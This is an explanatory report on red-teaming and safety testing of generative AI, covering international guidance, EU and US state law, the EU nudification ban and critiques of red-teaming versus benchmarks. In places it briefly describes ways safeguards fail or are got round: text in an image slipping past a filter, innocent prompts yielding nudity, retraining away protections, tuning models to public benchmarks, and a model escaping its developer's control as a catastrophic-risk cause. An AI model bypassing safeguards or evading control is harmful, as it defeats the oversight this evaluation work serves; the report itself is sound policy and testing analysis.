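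The guide is for systems built around a language model, but it says that these now handle images and voice. In March 2025, the institute added examples of attacks that use images. In one, a prohibited word placed in a picture gets past a text filter. OpenAI had tested GPT-4V for the same weakness two years earlier. But the guide's detailed worked example is a system that looks up information before it answers, so a company testing an image editor would have to adapt the method on its own. The institute's companion guide, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, has sample test items for multimodal models.

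After an exercise under the Japanese guide, the red team reports which attacks it tried, why it judged any of them successful, and whether the system's operators noticed. The product's managers then write a final report for the company's own use. The institute wants the red team's report kept under strict security rather than published, because attackers could use it. It also advises companies to repeat red-teaming after release and, if necessary, after a fix. But the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan, so a company that wants a retest may have to assemble a new team.

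An international standard might eventually settle some of the differences between these guides. ISO/IEC, the joint programme of two international standards bodies, registered a project on red-teaming in April 2025. It covers red-teaming from planning to reporting for all types of AI system, which includes multimodal ones, though the scope doesn't name them. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered work. A companion project on assessing the quality of generative AI also includes red-teaming, but it covers only systems whose input and output are both text.

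Europe already has a finished standard for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223. HackerOne, which sells independent security testing, says in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* that the standard calls for security testing before release and encourages companies to use independent testers. The standard covers misuse, manipulation and leaks, so a company could follow it and still know little about whether its image generator stereotypes people.

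A company can ignore all of this guidance unless a law or a customer's contract requires it to comply. It can also claim to follow the guidance without anyone checking.

### The EU's adversarial-testing duty

The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 Key Definitions* gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training. Developers of these models must test them for systemic risks and document the tests, but the Act doesn't set a minimum number of tests or duration.

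This duty depends on the risk and doesn't name images, audio or video. A developer has to test images if they could contribute to a systemic risk, but otherwise may not have to. The results go into technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay, but neither the documentation nor the incident reports are necessarily made public.

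The Act lets developers do the adversarial testing themselves. Companies can help show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the company has tried and failed to find a suitable evaluator.

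Signatories always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Realistic voices and videos could well contribute to harmful manipulation. The code also mentions sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks to consider, but a signatory could conclude that its model's risk in these areas isn't systemic. An outside evaluator might then test only for risks related to weapons and hacking.

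The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August. The transparency rules that took effect the same day give more prominence to multimodal content. They require labels on deepfake images, video and audio, and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Labelling may help a voter recognise a fake ballot photo, but it is unrelated to how often a model produces one when asked.

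### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The table compares the three state laws with the EU's duty.

| Law | When it applies | Testing | Incident reports | Independent check |
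|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement began in August 2026 | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Without undue delay | Outside evaluators, if the developer signed the code |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developer chooses how to assess catastrophic risks and publishes its approach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developer chooses how to assess catastrophic risks and publishes its approach | 72 hours | None required |
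| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developer chooses how to assess catastrophic risks and publishes its approach | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual audit |

None of the three state laws specifies a red-teaming method. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their protections. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that developers describe this commitment themselves. A company that used no outside testers could apparently comply by saying so.

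Illinois also requires developers to produce a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also list the model's "modalities", such as text or audio, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California has a similar requirement. A developer must therefore disclose that its model generates images, but does not have to explain how it tested them. A system card can serve as the report, and many system cards already contain far more.

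Illinois goes furthest on independent checks by requiring an outside auditor to assess each year whether a large developer has complied with the law. The requirement applies from 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from a fee that doesn't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor access to the material it reasonably needs and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

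An audit of this kind differs from red-teaming because the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, many of which the company wrote itself. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to the rules that require companies to disclose information to investors. On its face, the law doesn't let the state decide which models or outputs are bad. If a developer's published plan omits image testing, an auditor could find no violation without learning how the model responds to photos.

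Audits are still useful because they make it harder for a developer that has promised to test every release with outside experts to quietly skip the tests before a deadline. In Illinois, a developer that skips them also risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties, so a person harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

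Illinois also plans to give the public, as well as developers, a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the law. This would usefully add to the voluntary routes that outsiders use now, but limiting it to critical incidents leaves out most of what testers like Mindgard have found in images.

### Most image harms aren't catastrophic

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Illinois's law follows the same general template, and New York's also addresses catastrophic risk.

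In January 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images, including images of children. This was a very serious failure, but it would almost certainly not count as a catastrophic risk under California's definition. Fake pictures of ballot fraud probably wouldn't either. A model that misreads medicine packets for blind users might injure more than 50 people over several years, but not in a single incident.

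A reasonable argument for keeping these laws narrow is that companies and regulators have limited time, a biological weapon could kill far more people than a fake photo, and other laws deal with many everyday harms. For example, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish non-consensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks. But that law mostly applies after someone has made and shared an image, and it doesn't require developers to find out beforehand whether their products will make one.

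The catastrophic-risk laws may also influence where companies put their effort. If the law requires a published report on weapons and hacking but nothing on stereotypes or fake documents, managers will probably assign more of their safety staff to weapons and hacking. OpenAI's recent system cards emphasize hacking, which is consistent with this, though the company had its own reasons to worry about hacking before any of these laws applied.

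### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU has taken a different approach to sexual images by prohibiting AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images of real people or sexual images of children. The ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", which amended the AI Act in July.

The ban has three parts. Two apply to companies placing AI systems on the EU market, according to *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026), which describes the provisional deal reached in May. A company can't sell a system whose purpose is to make these images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the third part applies to people who use AI to make the images.

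The rule about reasonable safety measures matters most for general image tools. Regulators can easily act against an app that advertises its ability to undress people. But Grok's editing feature had many innocent uses, and xAI could have argued that undressing people was never its purpose. Under the new rule, a regulator can ask whether the company did enough to prevent that use.

This kind of law has advantages over a testing requirement. A company can't satisfy it by running a weak test and filing the report. The law doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new attack, and it leaves the developer free to use retraining, filters, account checks or anything else that works. A breach of the AI Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so large companies have a strong incentive to comply.

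Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the rule "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That description seems right for apps built to create such images, but it fits general image tools less clearly, because no developer can guarantee that its model will never produce a prohibited picture, and "reasonable" measures presumably allow some failures.

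It is hard to say how many failures reasonable protections would allow. Grok still complied with most of the Reuters reporters' prompts after X announced its curbs, and those protections are hard to call reasonable. OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 2% for Images 2.0 on sexual content, and only some of those pictures would fall under the ban. A regulator might well accept that rate, or might decide that it is too high for such a widely used tool. Either way, the regulator will need a test, so the ban could encourage systematic evaluation without requiring it.

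The law still limits testing for sexual images of children, but to test for sexual images of adults, a developer can work with volunteers who agree to the use of their photos. The ban covers only these two kinds of image, so it doesn't apply to gory pictures, fake government memos or guesses about a stranger's health.

### A new image editor with two weeks of private testing

Suppose a developer releases an image editor in the EU and the United States in December 2026. Users upload a photo and describe the change they want. Five employees red-teamed the editor for two weeks, fixed what they could, and wrote an internal report. The developer publishes nothing about the tests or the model.

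The company hasn't broken the voluntary guidance, since nobody has to follow it. It may even have followed the Japanese guide fairly closely, because under that guide a company may use its own red team and should keep the findings secure. The guide also recommends more red-teaming after release.

Whether the developer has broken the law depends mainly on how large the model is, as well as on what the editor does.

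Neither the EU's adversarial-testing duty nor the three state laws apply to a small company whose model is well below the computing thresholds. These rules all allow such a company to test its model privately for two weeks or not test it at all.

Under the AI Act, a mid-sized model could count as general-purpose without posing a systemic risk. Its developer would have to keep documentation of how it tested the model and publish a summary of the training data, but could keep the red-team report private.

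The EU AI Act requires developers of models above its systemic-risk threshold to carry out and document adversarial testing. Two weeks of testing by a developer's own staff might be enough, provided that they covered the systemic risks and documented their work. A red team that only tried to get the model to undress people in images and forge documents would probably miss most of those risks. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice also needs outside evaluators unless one of the exceptions applies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, so a developer in California has the same duties.

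If the editor runs on a new frontier model, California's law requires the developer to publish a transparency report by launch day, and a developer that publishes nothing could be fined up to $1 million. New York's and Illinois's laws don't apply until January. A large developer could probably comply with California's law by publishing a few pages stating, truthfully, that the model edits images, that the developer assessed the catastrophic risks and found them low, and that no outsiders took part. Readers of that report still wouldn't know whether the editor will undress people in photos.

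Many image generators are separate from their company's largest language model and may have taken much less computing power to train. The state laws require developers to report on frontier models, so even a very large developer might not have to report on its image editor. OpenAI's cards for its ChatGPT Images models may therefore be largely voluntary.

The rules on what the image editor produces apply to small companies too. The EU requires machine-readable marks on edited pictures and labels on deepfakes. If the editor will remove a stranger's clothes in a photo on request, and the developer has done little to prevent it, the developer has probably broken the nudification ban, however long it spent on red-teaming.

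The internal report could then help or hurt the developer. If testers tried 300 varied requests to undress consenting volunteers in photos and the editor refused every one, the report is decent evidence of reasonable safety measures, since the true failure rate for such requests is probably below 1%. But if several requests succeeded and the company launched the editor anyway, the report is evidence that it knew about the problem. Skipping the tests to avoid creating that evidence would be a bad legal strategy, because a company that never checked whether its photo editor undresses people would struggle to convince a regulator that its precautions were reasonable.

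## Has open-ended probing crowded out systematic surveys?

A developer that gives an image editor two weeks of private testing can truthfully say that it red-teamed the product, and many customers will find that reassuring. Some critics worry that developers settle for this kind of reassurance instead of surveying a product's weaknesses. No single critic makes the whole argument, which goes roughly like this:

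1. Developers and policymakers treat red-teaming as proof of care.
2. What a red team examines depends on who takes part and what they happen to try.
3. Developers rarely publish the results in a form that others can compare.
4. Nobody therefore knows which areas testers have never examined.
5. Money and attention go to striking single failures, so systematic surveys remain underdeveloped.

There is good evidence that testers' choices are uneven and that reporting is poor, but the claim that red-teaming has drawn money away from surveys is mostly inference.

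### Red-teaming as proof of care

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that the order's definition of red-teaming left open which flaws red teams should look for, who should take part and how they should report their findings. Even companies experienced in red-teaming asked NIST for more concrete guidance.

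CSET describes red-teaming as a vague term. A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to look for problems, but people often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

Feffer and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether red-teaming is "security theater", a precaution that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They think red-teaming can be valuable, and they accept that companies may use it well in private, but they think presenting it as the answer to every possible risk verges on security theater.

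They also conclude that public talk of red-teaming does more to calm regulators than to solve problems. This is their interpretation of policy documents, company reports and public comments; they didn't measure what regulators believed. The newer state laws on frontier AI give red-teaming less prominence because they let developers choose their own methods.

### What testers choose to examine

Feffer and colleagues studied six early red-teaming exercises, all of language models. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to trigger. Experts had more time and explored their subjects in more detail, but they had their own priorities, which depended partly on how the organisers had selected them.

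*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gives figures on how much the topics varied. The researchers, at Google and Google DeepMind, used software to sort almost 15,000 conversations into 20 topics. The conversations came from an Anthropic exercise, the DEF CON event, the researchers' own red-teaming, and ordinary users who had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. The table shows the share of each set that fell into five of the topics.

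| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | Weidinger and colleagues | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

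Each exercise concentrated on different problems, and none much resembled the users' complaints, partly because of the instructions given to testers. Weidinger and colleagues asked many of their testers to look for bias, and the DEF CON challenges included making a model reveal a fake credit card number.

The last row of the table shows how much an interface can limit a test. The testers working for Weidinger and colleagues could only type, so they could not have found a failure that required an uploaded picture. The table doesn't show that red teams missed 30% of safety failures, because users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful.

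Fixed tests can inherit these choices. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. They concluded that the way these people think about risk leads them to overlook the setting where a model is used, the type of interaction and who is using it. A benchmark that reuses such a collection will have the same gaps.

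### What outsiders can learn from the results

Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. One of the three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision against releasing the model, and it was often hard to tell from the reports whether the developer had dealt with them adequately.

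Reporting hasn't obviously improved much since then, judging by Kaur's review of developers' safety documents.

Outsiders therefore don't know which areas red teams have left untested, though a developer with good private records might. Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose.

Systematic tests have a similar problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) explicitly documented their blind spots.

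### Has red-teaming taken money from surveys?

To show that red-teaming had crowded out surveys, someone would need evidence that developers would have spent more on surveys if they had spent less on red-teaming. The published record doesn't contain the budgets needed for this comparison.

There's also no general shortage of benchmarks. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers keep submitting papers with new risk categories, benchmarks and datasets to the major AI conferences. Researchers call much of this work red-teaming, so open-ended probing and systematic surveys overlap more than the crowding-out argument suggests.

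Red-teaming may have become popular because good evaluations were already lacking, rather than having crowded them out. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in red-teaming. One of them, who worked on AI safety in industry, said in 2023 that the point of red-teaming was to make up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. Companies that can rely on red-teaming may feel less pressure to develop better evaluations, but this is speculation.

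Another practitioner complained that much of what AI companies called red-teaming was ordinary scanning they should have done before release. In his view, "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered." If he's right, the label can hide that routine checks weren't done, and a company could spend a lot on "red-teaming" without doing much open-ended probing.

The evidence about incentives is somewhat stronger. The competitions and bug bounties described earlier pay for successful attacks. None pays testers for carefully examining a dull area and finding nothing, although that result matters as much to a survey as a failure does. Journalists also have little reason to report that a voice assistant handled 300 Slovenian conversations properly. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms can make testers cluster even more.

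OpenAI's 2026 system cards for its image generators report automated tests but no outside red team, so open-ended probing seems to be missing from them. "Crowded out" is therefore too strong as a general description, even though systematic surveys of images, audio and video remain limited.

### What the critics want instead

The critics agree that testing a model with clever prompts isn't enough, but they disagree about what to add.

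Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to test products against clear safety specifications. A novelist's writing tool might reasonably produce material that a children's maths tutor should refuse, and a picture of two people kissing might be harmless or malicious depending on the circumstances. A tester therefore needs to know what the product is for and what counts as a breach.

They also want tests to resemble real attacks. Attackers can hold long conversations with a hosted model, but the company may ban them for making too many suspicious requests. They can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its protections. Testing is therefore misleading if it allows unlimited attempts on a hosted model or leaves out retraining for a downloaded one.

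Wang and colleagues' third priority is to test the whole system. An agent might safely create a sensitive image and save it on the user's computer, then do harm by emailing it to the wrong person. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues for testing AI and ordinary software together, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Wang and colleagues would also test each safeguard separately, because a strong filter can hide a weak one.

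They would give lower priority to "abstract social biases". Singh and colleagues would probably object, because they want testing to start from people's everyday experience of harm. They also want red teams to examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it. They point out that public red-teaming events usually invite people to test a finished system, when it's too late to influence what the company builds. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red-teaming to cover the whole development process, alongside tests of individual models.

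A 2023 public challenge that Singh and colleagues describe suggests that the two sides don't differ so much. Participants looked for innocent requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. One request for people eating a particular meal produced racist stereotypes, and some ordinary words about the beach produced nudity. The stereotypes are a social bias, but a concrete one that a product specification could easily prohibit.

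CSET makes more practical recommendations:

- Red-team whole systems, and repeat the exercise as they change.
- Release a model to a small group first, to learn how ordinary users behave.
- Measure how much testers have to alter a prompt to get past each version's guardrails.
- Have NIST or a similar body collect and publish best practices.

Measuring changes to a prompt works best for text, where software can count the characters or words that differ. Testers would need some other measure for a photograph or a tone of voice.

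CSET also considers how to give companies a reason to test well. Making them liable for harm might help, but harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify. CSET suggests that narrow rules about certain content, such as non-consensual intimate images, may be more politically feasible. The EU's nudification ban is one such rule.

OpenAI conceded much of the critics' case in 2024, when it told NIST that red-teaming alone is not "a sufficient risk measurement exercise" and can't establish how severe a risk is. It also said that expert red-teaming aims for breadth rather than depth. *Red-teaming* explains that a tester with a fixed amount of time can examine one kind of attack thoroughly or sample many kinds lightly. Neither approach measures the whole range of attacks.

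### What fixed tests miss

More systematic evaluation would have to address serious faults in existing benchmarks. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 looked for new examples of risks that researchers had anticipated but didn't fully understand, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour.

Most of the benchmarks were also fairly crude. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% tested single exchanges. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. These figures cover AI safety benchmarks in general, so the proportions for image, audio and video benchmarks could differ.

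About 89% of the benchmarks used a fixed set of data. Once fixed test questions are on the internet, a developer may unintentionally train a model on them, and the model can then pass because it has seen them before. Fixed questions also go out of date. For example, a set written for still photographs doesn't test a live video feature launched a year later.

A developer may also raise its benchmark score without making the product much safer. If it trains a model to refuse requests that resemble those in the benchmark, the score will rise, but a user who phrases a request differently may still get the model to comply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

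Red-teaming is less vulnerable to these problems because testers can change their approach. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that generative models are hard to benchmark because their possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited, their training data are too large to inspect, and people keep finding new uses for them. Microsoft's red team likewise sees its job as going beyond benchmarks.

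In all six of their case studies, Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That is a good reason to keep red-teaming, but it doesn't show which approach finds more failures overall, because they don't report how many the systematic methods found that the red teams missed.

### Ten recommendations for better benchmarks

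Yu and colleagues offer ten recommendations, which go well beyond writing more test questions:

1. State which risks the benchmark leaves out.
2. Add open-ended methods that can reveal new risks.
3. Treat known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety concerns.
4. Present results as observed failure rates, and relate them to how often people make such requests.
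5. Justify any scale of severity.
6. Report uncertainty, and allow a safety margin when applying the results to real use.
7. Define each harm, and say whose values the definition reflects.
8. Record the exact versions of the model, questions and grader.
9. Base the tests on how people really use the product.
10. Revise the benchmark regularly, with help from the people whom failures affect.

Relating test results to real use could change how developers rank risks. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once evaluators account for how often the relevant requests occur. Doing this analysis for image generators would require companies to share data on what people ask for.

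The AIR 2024 benchmark shows that a broad list of risks is feasible. Its list comes from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of its detailed categories. But AIR 2024 tests single exchanges and gives refusal rates without confidence intervals, so a broad list of risks is not enough for a good survey.

### A maintained test set with a secret part

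The critics of red-teaming want more structure, while Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to include more exploration. One way to combine the two is to turn red-team discoveries into a test set that is kept up to date. OpenAI described a version of this in 2024, using findings as "seeds". Staff generate examples from the seeds, experts usually label those examples, and the resulting "golden set" is used to test future models.

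Yu and colleagues suggest a portal where outside red teamers can submit their findings. The benchmark's maintainers would check each submission, add it to a numbered version of the benchmark and credit the finder. Mindgard's prompt for gory pictures would be an obvious entry.

Keeping part of the set secret would make gaming easier to detect. Suppose the maintainers randomly divide 2,000 cases into a public half and a secret half. A model fails on 10 public cases (1%) and 60 secret ones (6%). Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer has probably tuned the model to the public cases, perhaps by accident.

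The secret half won't stay secret indefinitely, because outsiders testing a hosted model have to send the test cases to the company's servers, where the company could record them. The maintainers would have to keep replacing old cases with new ones, which is another reason to connect the benchmark to regular red-teaming.

A developer could run the public half itself, but an industry consortium or a government institute would be better suited to keeping the secret half. The main cost would be paying people to reproduce reports, write variations and label outputs. None of the proposals includes a budget, so it's hard to say how large a set anyone could afford to maintain.

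There is also little evidence that this design finds more failures than red-teaming and benchmarks used separately. *StepSafe* (2026) describes an automated version. Each round targets the safety monitor's past mistakes and categories with too few examples, and the evaluation suite excludes every case the red-teaming produced.

### Sending testers to the empty cells

Another design uses a coverage map like the 4,800-cell grid described earlier, and assigns testers to cells that nobody has examined. STAR, the method that Weidinger and colleagues developed, works in a similar way. Software fills in a template to give each tester up to five instructions:

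- which rule to make the model break
- how aggressively to try
- what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information
- to choose a topic before starting
- which demographic group to target, if the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes

The tester then talks to the model freely, for about 16 turns on average. Two other people judge whether the model broke the rule, and a third gives an opinion if those two strongly disagree. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

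The method gave Weidinger and colleagues considerable control over what the testers examined. Attacks covered demographic groups fairly evenly, except for a few from which the team couldn't recruit enough people. The team also found that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, even though there was no significant difference by race or gender alone. A loose collection of successful attacks could easily have hidden this pattern.

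These results don't show that STAR finds more failures than open-ended red-teaming. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with existing ones from the other exercises, which involved different models and testers. They tested only written English, though they believe the method would extend to other languages and kinds of output. All their participants lived in the United States.

STAR's participants spent 3,236 hours on red-teaming and judging, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that rate, one conversation in each of the 4,800 cells would take around 1,860 hours, roughly one person's full-time work for a year. A large developer or testing firm could easily afford this, and a well-funded university group probably could too. But 300 conversations per cell would take about 557,000 hours. STAR therefore seems practical for a first look at every cell, followed by automated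 tests to estimate failure rates in the cells that look worst.

Some testers would do worse under this system. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that detailed instructions may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge, and suggest treating the instructions as a starting point in such cases. A developer could also reserve some of each tester's time for free exploration, so that the map isn't limited to things the company already thought of.

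An experiment could test whether assigning cells to testers helps. A developer could randomly divide 200 testers into two groups, have each tester spend eight hours on the same image editor, and assign cells to only one group. Graders who didn't know which group a failure came from would count the distinct failures in each category and rate their severity. The testing would take 1,600 hours, about as many as the STAR team spent on red-teaming alone.

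### Reporting effort and untested areas

The easiest change would be for each red team to report which areas it tested and how thoroughly. Feffer and colleagues ask for reports that cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model had been through. They also want red teams to name important areas they knowingly left out.

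A hypothetical report on a voice and image assistant might include these rows:

| Area | Testers | Hours | Conversations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English, scams | 12 | 90 | 400 | 9 |
| Spoken Polish, scams | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Uploaded photos, guesses about health | 6 | 40 | 350 | 4 |
| Live video, any harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

Ten conversations in Polish are too few to rule out frequent failures, but without the columns for effort, Polish would look like the safest area in the table. The last row shows where the next red team should start.

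This reporting would take little extra work, because a well-run exercise already keeps most of these records. It wouldn't reveal any failures by itself, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps later teams find more. Even if every row of the map were filled, the rarest failures would go undetected, given Kaur's limit on how many tests are feasible.

A developer could publish the broad categories it hasn't tested and show the details only to an auditor or a government institute. Companies might object that a list of untested areas would help attackers choose what to try. That concern is reasonable for a detailed method or an unfixed security flaw, but less convincing for a category as broad as "live video", since an attacker can open the app and try it.

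Lawyers may be more worried than security staff, since a published gap could become evidence against the company if someone is harmed there. Voluntary reporting would then disadvantage the most candid developers, which is a good argument for requiring every large developer to use a common format. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors could check such a report if a frontier developer had promised one, but the law doesn't require it to promise one.
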